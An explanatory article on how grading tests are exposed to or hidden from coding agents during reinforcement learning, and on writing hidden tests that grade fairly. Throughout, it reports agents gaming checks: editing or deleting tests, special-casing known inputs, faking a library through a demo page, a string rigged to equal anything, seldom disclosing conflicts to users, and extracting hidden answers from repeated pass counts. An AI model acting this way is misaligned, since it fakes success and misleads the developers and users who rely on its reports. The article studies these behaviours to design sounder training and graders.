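# Withholding grading tests so that coding agents must build their own checks

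## How tests grade a coding agent, and what withholding them changes

A coding agent is a software system that uses a language model to program on its own. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and decides when it has finished. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards. For programming tasks, the reward usually comes from automated tests, which are short programs that run software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Whoever builds the training tasks decides whether the agent may use those tests while it works. If it may not, it has to find its own evidence that the code is right.

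Grading tests are the tests whose results decide the reward. They are hidden if the agent can neither read nor run them while it works. Visible tests are tests the agent can read or run, whether or not they count towards the grade. A self-written check is any check the agent makes itself, from a full test file to a one-line trial run.

### From request to reward

Each training task comes with an environment, which is an isolated computer that holds a copy of a software project, the tools the agent may use, and a grader. The grader is a program that runs the grading tests on the finished work and returns the result. The agent receives a written request called the task statement, and one complete attempt at the task is called a rollout. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes a typical set-up with four tools: a command line, a search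 function, a file editor and a submit action that ends the attempt. After each action, the agent sees only the text that the tool printed.

An invented example makes the steps concrete. A calendar library, a package of code that other programs use to handle appointments, has no way to merge overlapping time ranges. The task statement asks for one and sets six requirements:

1. A new function, `merge_ranges`, takes a list of time ranges and returns a list.
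2. Ranges that overlap become one range that covers them all.
3. Ranges that only touch, such as 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00, also become one.
4. The returned list runs in order of start time.
5. The function leaves the list it received unchanged.
6. A range that ends before it starts raises a `ValueError`, the programming language's standard error for a bad value.

The task's author has written 12 hidden tests, two for each requirement. These are called fail-to-pass tests because they fail on the starting code, which lacks the function, and pass on the reference solution, which is known to be correct and is hidden from the agent. Another 100 tests come from the library's own test suite, which the agent can run. They cover what the library already did, such as repeating an appointment every week, and are called pass-to-pass tests because they must pass both before and after the change. Builders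 can validate the tests mechanically. In *The Verification Horizon*, for instance, the Qwen Team (2026) accepts a grader only if it fails the project without the original fix and passes it with the fix in place.

The agent reads the statement, finds out how the library stores a time range and writes the function. Its code sorts the ranges by start time and goes through them in order. If the next range begins before or exactly when the current one ends, the code sets the current range's end to the next one's. The agent tries 9:00–11:00 with 10:00–12:00 and gets 9:00–12:00. It then runs the library's existing tests, which pass, and submits. The grader runs all 112 tests. One hidden test supplies 9:00–17:00 and 10:00–11:00, a short meeting inside a long one, and the function returns 9:00–11:00, dropping six hours of the day. The other 11 fail-to-pass tests pass, as do all 100 pass-to-pass tests.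 Designers turn such results into a reward in different ways. Jain's rule, the simplest, gives 1 if every selected test passes within five minutes and 0 otherwise, so this rollout earns 0.

A single rollout provides little information, so the training system runs the same task several times. Jain used eight rollouts per task, as did Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, a study from the data company Surge AI. The rollouts differ because a language model picks each fragment of text at random, according to probabilities it computes. Suppose two of the eight happen to try a range inside another range, find the fault and fix it. Those two earn 1 and the other six earn 0, so the average is 0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text from the two above-average rollouts more probable and the text from the other six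 less probable.

The reward applies to the whole rollout, so every step gets credit whether or not it helped. The decision to try a nested range is rewarded along with the repair, which is how an agent could learn to test its work even when the grading tests are hidden. But pointless steps are rewarded too. Jain reports that agents sometimes stumbled into a correct patch and then kept making noisy changes, and that rewarding these rollouts destabilised training.

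### Informing and grading

A test can reveal faults while the agent can still fix them, and it can grade the finished work. In ordinary software development, the same test suite does both. An engineer runs it while making a change, and colleagues rely on it when deciding whether to accept the change.

Hiding a test stops the agent from using it for feedback, but the test still determines the reward. If the agent in the calendar example had been able to run the nested-range test, it would have seen a failure message, changed one line and earned a reward of 1. The finished code and the reward would have been the same as in the two successful rollouts, but training would have reinforced repairing a fault that the grader reported instead of looking for one that nobody had reported.

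A designer can also give the agent one set of tests and grade it with another. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 very long programming tasks, gives the agent visible checks for most tasks and keeps stricter hidden ones for the final score. Many such arrangements are possible between full access to the grading tests and none.

### Programming contests and SWE-bench

Secret test cases are much older than coding agents. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces automatic grading of programs back to Stanford University in 1961. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, followed in 1970, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils, in 1989. The ICPC's handbook for problem authors, *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff,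 Furon and colleagues, 2026), was first published in 1988. It tells judges to prepare public samples that show contestants what the program should do and secret cases that decide whether a submission counts. A team whose submission is rejected learns only the kind of failure, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", and gets a 20-minute penalty if it solves the problem later. The Olympiad of the mid-2000s was stricter and gave contestants no results until the session was over.

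People who ran these contests had already noticed the trade-off. Cormack, Munro and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Structure, Scoring and Purpose of Computing Competitions* that blind testing "emphasizes validation and testing" and that a lack of feedback may promote self-evaluation but could also add frustration and pressure. They doubted that all-or-nothing scoring with no chance to learn from mistakes was the best way to foster those skills. Their proposals included giving contestants more feedback and awarding points for good test cases.

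*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an AI system that wrote programs to solve contest problems. Complete test cases for these problems were often unavailable, and incomplete ones let through false positives, which are incorrect solutions that the grader accepts. Generating extra tests and filtering cut the estimated false-positive rate from 62% to 4%.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) moved the method from puzzles to real projects in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 open-source Python projects and kept the 2,294 that had resolved a reported issue, changed the project's test files, and turned at least one test from failing to passing. For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix. The tests that came with the human fix grade the model's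 change, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing functions still work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a screened subset of 500 tasks, stated explicitly that agents do not see the tests.

Jain's training tasks and the repository tasks of Mehta and colleagues follow the same pattern. A bad test does more harm in training than in evaluation, because it alters the agent rather than just misstating a score. The Qwen Team point out that false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour, while false negatives (correct solutions that the grader rejects) penalise correct behaviour.

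### The case for withholding

An agent that can run the grading tests has little reason to judge its own work. It can keep editing its code and rerunning the tests until none fail. If it can also read the tests, it can special-case them by writing code that returns the expected answers for the known inputs without solving the general problem. An automated review by the Qwen Team flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of one model's training rollouts.

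*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared the same task with and without a grader that the agent could run. Two commercial agents, one using a Claude model and one a GPT model, had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. In six runs, the agent had no access to the grading suite of 222 tests. In the other twelve, it could run the suite and see the names of the tests that failed, but not their code. The agent ran the suite in eleven of those twelve runs and finished each of the eleven with 221 or 222 passes. But the tests operated the table through a demonstration page, and in seven of the eleven runs the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into that page. The library's own version was unused or missing, although the task statement had asked for a library. The Claude agent also wrote 10 or 11 test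 files in each run without access to the suite, but none in its six runs with access. The experiment used a single task and agents that had already finished training, so it shows how access affects an agent's conduct, but does not directly show what an agent would learn from it.

Users who ask a coding agent for a feature seldom supply a program that can tell whether the feature is right. In SWE-bench, for example, the fail-to-pass tests arrived in the same pull request as the fix, so the person who first read the issue did not have them. Epoch AI, a research group, says the model starts with what a project maintainer would see, which is the old code and the issue description. An agent that always had the grading tests in training has practised satisfying tests that it will seldom have in use. Mehta and colleagues argue that when the grading tests are hidden, an agent's own tests of the stated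 requirements are its best evidence about its reward, so rollouts that test well should succeed more often. Their agent did come to test more broadly, but they made only one training run and had no comparison run with visible tests.

### The case against

An engineer who lacks a test for a new feature can usually still run the existing suite, try the product and ask a colleague what the request meant. An agent in a sealed environment can often only run the existing suite. Desai and colleagues, whose tasks have time limits of two to ten hours, warn that fully hidden tests may force task writers to over-specify their instructions, because the text has to include everything the agent would otherwise have learned from feedback. In the calendar task, without requirement 3, a sensible programmer could leave 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 as two ranges, and the grader would fail that choice. But with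 requirement 3 and five more like it, the request looks less like something a user would type.

When the task description omits something a hidden test requires, the agent can fail despite doing good work. One SWE-bench issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a deprecation warning, a notice that the setting will disappear, in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for that reason. Many faulty tasks remained even after screening. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers re-examined 138 of the 500 screened tasks and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. They had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower,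 but those faults alone affect about 16% of it. An agent that could read such a test would see the required wording and comply. Hiding a test that doesn't match its description makes it unfair, and in training it means that good work earns no reward.

Withholding the tests also gives the agent less feedback. With visible tests, it can see which case failed while it is still working. Hidden tests only contribute to a single score at the end, which in Jain's training covered about 40 steps. Training with visible tests also uses a single score, but more rollouts succeed, and this kind of reinforcement learning needs a mix of successes and failures. If none of the eight calendar rollouts tries a nested range, all eight earn 0 under the all-or-nothing rule. Since no rollout scores above the average, the model learns nothing from them, even though they came within one case of a correct solution.

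Withholding the tests does not make an agent check its work well, either. In the six runs without access to the tests, Ma and colleagues found that the agents had built real but unfinished libraries, which passed 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. The agents had written their own tests, but those did not exercise the interactive behaviour where the gaps were. One agent considered testing in a real browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". Training is supposed to correct that kind of judgement, but it can do so only if the agent judges better in some rollouts than in others. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) describes a compromise in which the agent must begin with its own verification scripts but is also given the test code, because a passing solution would otherwise be "exceptionally difficult".

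## Choosing which tests the agent may see

A designer can let the agent edit the grading tests, read them, run them without reading them, or learn only how many passed. This access can cover all or part of the suite, and the designer can delay it until the agent has finished a first version. A test that the agent can read helps it check whether its code works, but also fills gaps in the task statement, because the test contains the exact names, values and error messages that the task's author expected. When being able to read the tests raises an agent's score, either effect may be the cause.

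### Full access

In most software projects the tests sit in the same repository as the code, and an engineer who finds a wrong test corrects it. An agent with the same access can also delete a failing test or change its expected answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents take such shortcuts. It used tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task statement. In the "one-off" version of a task, a single expected value changes, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the test file requires both values. A one-off version of the calendar task might require 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 to stay separate, which contradicts requirement 3.

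The instructions told the agents to follow the statement, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct solution would fail the tests, so agents could pass only by cheating. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one task, GPT-5 created a string that counted as equal to any other string, so it passed a test that compared it with two different strings.

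Zhong and colleagues tested finished models from 2025 and did not train any. Their percentages describe how those models behaved when a shortcut was available. They did not measure what an agent would learn from training with editable tests. The effect would probably be bad, because a rollout that passed by editing the tests would earn the full reward.

Newer models still cheat on such tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) covers 600 attempts at impossible coding tasks, made in September and October 2026. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts, although it had endorsed no shortcuts when given 200 written dilemmas in the same study. Across three models, the agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 attempts where it cheated.

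Some of the benchmark's altered test files are broken, for instance because they no longer compile. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Zhong and colleagues had screened the altered tests by checking that both the original fix and the unchanged code failed them, but a file that does not compile passes that check. The published rates for the SWE-bench half are therefore approximate.

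Full access to the tests suits tasks that require updating them, for example when a requested change makes an old test obsolete. The grader then needs its own copy of the tests. The grader for *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent, discards the agent's changes to any file that the hidden tests include and installs its own version, so the agent can't raise its score by weakening a graded test.

### Read-only access

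Zhong and colleagues compared three settings on the SWE-bench tasks: full access, read-only access and hidden tests. In the read-only setting, they restored the test files before scoring. This worked especially well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing the tests, but agents could still special-case the tests or rig comparisons. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks, whereas read-only access preserved them. They recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only where that is feasible.

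Hiding the altered tests removes the opportunity to cheat, because an agent that cannot see them has no way of knowing which wrong answers would pass. The near-zero cheating rate therefore reveals little about the agent's inclination to cheat. The drop in legitimate performance is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from requirements that SWE-bench problem statements omit rather than from weaker checking.

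Reading a test can distort a solution even when the agent is not trying to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* describes a run on Carbon, a PHP date library. The agent noticed that the visible tests explicitly set the library's conversion factors to their default values and still expected calendar arithmetic, so it added a condition to fit that configuration. The condition may be right, but the agent derived it from a test's set-up, and it could fail on inputs that no visible test covers.

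Instructions can partly substitute for restrictions. On the conflicting contest problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, which involve large projects with many files, it only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and flag a task for a human reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks further, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

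Read-only access to the tests makes most sense when the tests are the specification. For example, an engineer who ports a library to another language often has the old library's test suite and an instruction to make it pass. For most other work, an agent trained with read-only access gets little practice at deciding what to test.

### Own checks first, supplied tests later

SWE-Playground, the system described in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, delays access to the tests instead of denying it. To build a practice project from scratch, an agent lays out the empty files, another writes the tests, and then an agent implements the project one task at a time. Access is delayed only during implementation.

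The prompt for that stage forbids the agent to read or run the supplied tests until it believes the work is finished. The agent first writes the code from the task description, and it may write its own scripts to check the result. It may then run and read the supplied tests and fix any problems they reveal, but it may never edit them. SWE-Playground restores the original test files before grading.

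The delay depends only on the agent following the instruction, because the test files are in its copy of the project from the beginning and it can read them early. A designer could enforce the delay by adding the files only after the agent declares a first version complete.

Under reinforcement learning, this setup would also weaken the agent's incentive to check its own work well, because the grade depends on the code after the supplied tests have helped correct it. An agent that checks carelessly and then fixes everything from the failure messages gets the same reward as one whose first version was right. Grading the first version separately would restore the incentive.

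SWE-Playground's own evidence comes from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 280 recorded attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 from the implementation stage. The model's score on SWT-Bench, where agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs, rose from 0.72% to 2.54%, a gain of a few tasks. The study has no comparison run without the delay.

The arrangement suits tests so rigid that no reasonable task statement could include all their requirements. The agent still gets some practice at checking its own work, then uses the supplied tests to get the details right.

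### Public tests for feedback, private tests for reward

Programming contests publish some sample tests and keep others secret, and early work on reinforcement learning for code adopted the same split. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used it to train Meta's Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, the problem collection from the AlphaCode project.

The model writes a program, and the training system runs it on the public tests. If one fails, the model receives the input, the expected output and its program's output, and it tries again. When a program passes the public tests, or after the third attempt, the system runs the private tests. The reward is 1 if every public and private test passes and −1 if any fails. The system subtracts 0.2 for a response that contains no valid code. To keep the model close to its starting point, the system also subtracts 0.05 × log(π/ρ), where π is the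 probability that the model in training gives its response and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it.

Gehring and colleagues split the tests for two reasons. The feedback contains expected outputs, so a model rewarded on the same tests could copy those outputs into its next program. A small public set also runs faster than a full suite.

The 70-billion-parameter model solved 27.5% of the test problems before training and 40.1% afterwards, with three attempts per problem. It had learned to use the failure reports. Its repairs succeeded less often when the researchers replaced those reports with ones from an unrelated problem.

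They then tested whether more feedback would help the finished models. The public sets had a median of one test per problem. In this experiment the models instead received results from 20 tests per problem, including private ones, with details of up to eight failures, including the expected answers. The 70-billion-parameter model improved only from 38.0% to 41.2% on the test problems (the baseline differs slightly from the main result). The 8-billion-parameter model, which had not trained with such long reports, fell from 16.0% to 14.4%.

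RLEF comes from an earlier stage of the field, and its models had no tools, could not run code and never chose what to test. They received failure reports automatically and learned to respond to them. The split between visible and private tests still suits short, self-contained problems, where one or two sample tests show the format and the private tests check that the solution works generally.

### A development suite and a stricter final one

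SWE-Marathon uses a similar division for projects that Desai and colleagues estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The agent may run the visible checks as often as it likes. Hiding every check would have given a cleaner measurement, but it would have required the over-specified instructions that Desai and colleagues warn against. The instructions instead describe the desired outcome and leave the method to the agent.

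A few tasks have no visible tests because the required output is explicit enough for the agent to check against the specification. In one, the agent must find strong alignments between networks of interacting proteins, and the grader scores them with an objective function.

The hidden checks can be of a different type from the visible ones. For a C compiler, the grader runs 896 tests that compare it with the standard compiler gcc. Some tasks have a speed requirement, which the grader applies after the correctness checks pass. For others, the grader reruns the program with random seeds or data that the agent has not seen. For several copies of commercial products, an AI agent tests the copy by operating its interface as a user would.

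The hidden tests have to be harder than the visible ones without requiring anything the task statement omits. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this with visible tests that exercise each feature alone and hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user might. In the calendar library, one visible test could merge some ranges and another could repeat an appointment every week, while a hidden test could merge the repeated appointments. Every leading agent in the study passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower. Such a gap doesn't prove cheating, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, because an agent may have missed a case.

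Giving agents visible checks does not stop them from trying to cheat either. Desai and colleagues used a language model to help audit 1,300 attempts at their tasks and found attempted exploits in 13.8%.

Showing the agent some tests and hiding others suits work that lasts for hours or days. The main danger in training is that the agent learns to consider the job finished once the visible tests pass. The hidden tests discourage this only if they often fail work that passes the visible ones.

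### Only the existing tests

In the calendar example, as in much training on real repositories, the agent can run the project's existing tests but cannot see the tests of the new behaviour.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how much the tests for earlier requests help an agent with the next one. Its benchmark gives agents a series of requests on the same codebase. In one experiment, the agent started from code that had passed the tests for all the earlier requests and was asked for the next change. The experiment was run twice, once with the developers' tests for the earlier requests in the repository and once without them. The tests for the new request stayed hidden both times.

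The visible tests raised success by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models with clean runs in both conditions. Without the tests, these models succeeded on roughly 93% to 95% of the requests, so the visible tests prevented a large share of the remaining failures. The gain was about the same whether an agent or human developers had written the underlying code.

Cuadron and Gupta attribute the gain to the old tests, which showed the agent when a change broke something that had worked before and revealed names, function signatures and conventions that the next hidden tests relied on. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, so the 4 to 5 points overstate what the agents gained from checking alone. It also covers only single requests, so it does not show how the benefit would build up over a long series of them.

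Showing the agent only the existing tests suits ordinary maintenance, where developers also start with those tests. They protect against breaking old behaviour, but the agent must find its own evidence that the new behaviour is correct. The main risk is false confidence, as when the calendar agent submitted its faulty function after the old tests passed.

### Nothing visible

If the designer removes the old tests too, the agent has only the task statement, the code and whatever it can run. This is normal for a new program, which has no old tests. It also works where the agent can easily check an answer against the statement, as in the protein-network task. In an established project, removing the old tests makes the task less realistic, though it forces the agent to think about what its change might break.

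RLEF includes a training run without any test feedback. The 8-billion-parameter model still made three attempts at each problem, but between them it received only an instruction to try again. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the version trained with feedback from public tests and 10.5% for the original model. This suggests that hiding every test hurts a model that cannot run its own programs, since it gets no new information between attempts. The experiment does not cover coding agents that can use a command line to produce their own information.

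### How repeated verdicts leak a hidden suite

An agent that never reads the hidden tests can still learn about them from the results of repeated submissions. Suppose the calendar agent may submit ten times, and each time it learns how many of the 12 hidden tests passed. There are 13 possible counts, from 0 to 12, so each result carries at most log₂(13), or about 3.7 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten results carry at most 10 × log₂(13), or about 37 bits. If the grader names the failing tests, each result carries up to 12 bits and ten carry up to 120. If the grader reports only "pass" or "fail", the agent stops at its first pass, so only 11 sequences of results are possible, and together the results carry at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits.

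An agent can learn more from the counts by experimenting. Suppose each hidden test covers only one requirement, and the agent's first version passes 11 of them. The agent then changes its code to stop merging ranges that touch, and the count drops to 9, so both tests of that requirement had been passing. Next it restores that behaviour and stops merging ranges that overlap. The count drops only to 10, because one of the two overlap tests was already failing. The agent has now located its fault without writing any tests of its own.

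Fixed answers from a small range are even easier to extract. If 12 tests each expect yes or no for an input the agent knows, the agent can submit a set of guesses, then change one answer at a time and watch whether the number of passed tests rises or falls. After 12 submissions it knows all 12 answers and can write them into its code without solving the problem.

Statisticians know this problem from held-out data, which they set aside to check conclusions drawn from other data. Each time an analyst consults the held-out set and adjusts the analysis, the set becomes a little less independent of the analysis. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm that controls access to the held-out set. It compares the analyst's result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which the analyst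 already had. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added.

Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that a contestant in a machine-learning competition can raise their public leaderboard score without learning anything about the problem. The contestant submits random answers, keeps the sets that happen to score above average, and combines them by majority vote. As a remedy, Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin.

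The guarantees in both papers need far more data than a coding task usually has. With 12 tests, noise large enough to hide the result of one test would shift the score by a twelfth. But the advice still applies that a grader should give feedback rarely and in little detail, and that the final grade should come from tests that have never been used for feedback. The ICPC's 20-minute penalty for a rejected submission similarly discourages teams from querying the grader often.

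Telling an agent only whether its work passed still helps considerably. Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, and repeated the message after each unsuccessful repair. The share of faults repaired rose from about 30% to between 54% and 59% over eight rounds, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as sending the failure message three times.

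Repeated submissions can also increase cheating, even when they leak nothing about the tests. Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback for agents that could already read the tests. This raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. They suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after legitimate attempts have failed.

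Training also leaks information about a hidden suite, but more slowly. With eight rollouts per task and a reward of 0 or 1, each visit to a task can feed up to eight bits about its tests into the model's parameters. The agent sees no verdict while it works, but over many visits the model could learn the quirks of a particular suite, such as the exact wording required in an error message. Training on many tasks and repeating each one only rarely limits this.

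### The options compared

| What the agent can see | Where it suits | What training would reward | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading tests, with permission to edit | Changes that make old tests obsolete, if the grader keeps its own copy | Getting the suite to pass by any route | Deleted or weakened tests |
| Grading tests, read-only | Ports and other work where the suite is the specification | Satisfying known tests | Special-casing, or logic fitted to the tests' examples |
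| Grading tests, but only after a first version | Tests too rigid for a statement to describe fully | Repairing from failure reports, with some practice at self-written checks | Early looks at the tests, and careless checks that cost nothing |
| Public samples, with private tests for the reward | Short, self-contained problems | Using failure reports and writing general solutions | Little practice at choosing what to test |
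| A development suite, with stricter hidden checks | Projects that last hours or days | Building on broad feedback and looking beyond it | Stopping as soon as the visible suite passes |
| Only the project's existing tests | Fixes and features in established software | Testing new behaviour unaided | False confidence when the old suite passes |
| No tests | New programs, and answers that are easy to check against the statement | Finding all the evidence unaided | Too few successes to learn from, and failures over unstated requirements |

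## Writing a task that hidden tests can grade fairly

An agent cannot use a hidden test to fill gaps in the task statement. If the test depends on a function name, an error message or an ordering that appears in neither the statement nor the existing code, the agent can pass only by guessing it or by remembering the original fix. One SWE-bench Verified task involves a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The agent must make the diagrams include type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. OpenAI found that the tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the human fix introduced and the statement does not mention. A solution that draws the right diagrams but has no function of that name fails when the tests try to import the function.

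*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. No finite set of tests fully achieves this, but the definition helps to tell a hard test from an unfair one. A hidden test may use an input that the statement never mentions, as long as the statement and the code determine the right output. In the calendar task, the test with a short meeting inside a long one is fair because requirement 2 is for one range that covers all the overlapping ones, so an agent that thinks of this case can work out the answer. A test is unfair if its expected output depends on a choice that only the reference solution records, because the agent cannot discover that choice by checking its work more carefully.

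### How correct work fails and incorrect work passes

Tests from real projects are often unfair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so accidental features of that change can become conditions for passing. In one example from *The Verification Horizon*, the whole task statement is "Code to delete a dataset", but the test expects an output message that contains the original programmer's typo.

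Some mismatches between a task's description and its tests are harder to spot. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less common programming languages, describes a task to make a program accept descriptions in a second text format. Claude Opus 5.5 did this correctly in three separate attempts but failed each time, because the tests also required the program to convert descriptions from the old format to the new one, as the human fix happened to do.

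Other tests check for more than the task statement describes. A pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one function. The SWE-bench Verified task based on it describes only one of them, but its tests check all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

False positives mostly come from tests that check too little. Another *Longtail-SWE* task asks the agent to remove a certain kind of declaration throughout a large codebase. One of the Opus patches left five of these declarations in place but still passed, because the tests examined only a few of the affected types. In an extreme case from the Qwen Team's collection, the statement describes a physics package that fails to load without an optional component, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations, so their result does not depend on whether the agent fixed the problem.

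### Deriving the tests from the requirements

A designer can avoid many of these faults by deriving each test from a requirement instead of from the fix. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that works this way. An AI agent picks a working feature of an open-source project, removes its core code and keeps the original as the reference solution. The agent in training must then rebuild the feature. The pipeline produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases.

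The pipeline first lists what the feature must do. The task statement defines the inputs, the observable behaviour and the public interface (the functions or commands that users and other programs call). The solver chooses the internal helper functions and algorithms.

An agent then maps each requirement to test inputs, including boundary cases, and runs the original code on them to get the expected results. Each test lists the requirement it covers. A test that matches no requirement is suspect, and if no test covers a requirement, a solution can pass without meeting it.

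Expected results from the original code bring back the old problem, because they include the code's accidental features along with the required ones. So an agent next reviews every assertion, a line in a test that compares an actual result with an expected one. It looks for restrictions that the statement does not support, such as exact wording, incidental ordering or internal structure, and replaces them with checks of behaviour. If an assertion depends on a private symbol, a name meant only for the project's own code, and no check of behaviour can replace it, the pipeline rejects the whole task. Under that rule, the pipeline would reject the diagram task unless its tests examined the diagrams.

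The pipeline then runs the revised tests in six fresh containers, which are isolated copies of the environment. The tests must fail in the two containers with the starting code and pass in the four with the reference solution. Repeating the runs helps catch flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, but four passes can easily miss them. A test that fails at random one time in ten passes all four runs with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, uses three runs and keeps a task only if the results are the same each time.

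None of these runs shows whether the tests accept a correct solution that differs from the reference. To check this, Ye and colleagues have a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent reads the attempts alongside the statement, the tests and the reference solution, and decides for itself whether each attempt meets the statement. If its judgment differs from the test result, it looks for a fault in the tests. The pipeline rejects tasks with confirmed faults.

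A frontier model then attempts each task several more times, and the pipeline keeps only tasks with both successes and failures. If every attempt fails, the task may be hard or its test may be unfair, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the results alone are not enough to tell which.

Agents' failed attempts at a task can reveal faults that reading the task misses. Dan and colleagues had an agent compare the statement, tests and reference solution for 731 tasks without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged, which left 161 tasks marked. Another model examined the failed runs of four agent set-ups and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which were not among the 161.

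A reviewer who has seen the reference solution may also mistake one of its arbitrary choices for the obvious one. To guard against this when repairing a task statement, Dan and colleagues have an engineer who has seen neither the original task nor the reference solution implement the edited text. They accept the repair only if that implementation passes the hidden tests. This requires skilled labour, and one success shows only that the statement was sufficient for one reader, but it reproduces the agent's position more closely than a review does.

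### An unfair test in the calendar task

Suppose the reference solution rejects a backward range with the message "end precedes start", and one of the two tests for requirement 6 checks for a `ValueError` with exactly those words. If an agent's function raises a `ValueError` with the message "range ends before it starts", it meets the task statement but fails the test, and under the all-or-nothing rule the whole rollout scores 0.

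Running the tests on known code doesn't reveal the fault, because the test fails on the starting code, which has no such function, and passes on the reference solution every time. The assertion review should catch it, because requirement 6 specifies the type of error but not its wording. If the review misses it, the trial attempts will probably reveal it. Four agents are likely to write four different messages and fail the same test, and the reviewer will find nothing wrong with their code.

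The author can fix the test by accepting any `ValueError`, but then a faulty function that raises one for every list would also pass. To catch that, the same test can check that the list merges without an error once the backward range is reversed. If the exact wording of the message matters, perhaps because another program searches for it, the author should keep the strict test and put the message in the task statement.

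### Automating the review

Training needs thousands of tasks, too many for engineers to read. The Qwen Team built a quality judge, an AI agent that explores a task's environment, runs commands and reads the tests. For clarity, the judge rates whether the statement gives an engineer enough information to make a meaningful attempt, on a four-step scale from well defined to nearly impossible to understand. For alignment, it checks whether the tests match the statement, are stricter than it or are more lenient. The judge runs several times on each task, and the results are combined by vote.

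The team compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators. If "clear" and "aligned" are the positive verdicts, as the names of the criteria suggest, precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the annotators shared. Recall is the share of the annotators' positive verdicts that the judge also reached. With three votes from the Qwen-Max model, the results were:

| Extra material for the judge | Clarity: precision / recall | Alignment: precision / recall |
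|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Worked examples and the reference solution | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Alignment is harder to judge because the judge has to understand the intended behaviour and then infer from source code what the tests check, and the two may differ in a single assertion. When given the reference solution, the judge recognised more of the aligned tasks, but annotators considered the tests misaligned in about a quarter of the tasks it accepted as aligned.

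The Qwen Team favours the version with the reference solution because it has the best combined score on alignment. A designer with plenty of tasks might prefer the version with examples alone, because losing a good task matters little when there are many others, while accepting a bad one puts wrong rewards into training. The evidence for choosing between them is thin, though, because the percentages are consistent with a benchmark of only 47 aligned tasks, where a gap of three points would reflect only a few verdicts.

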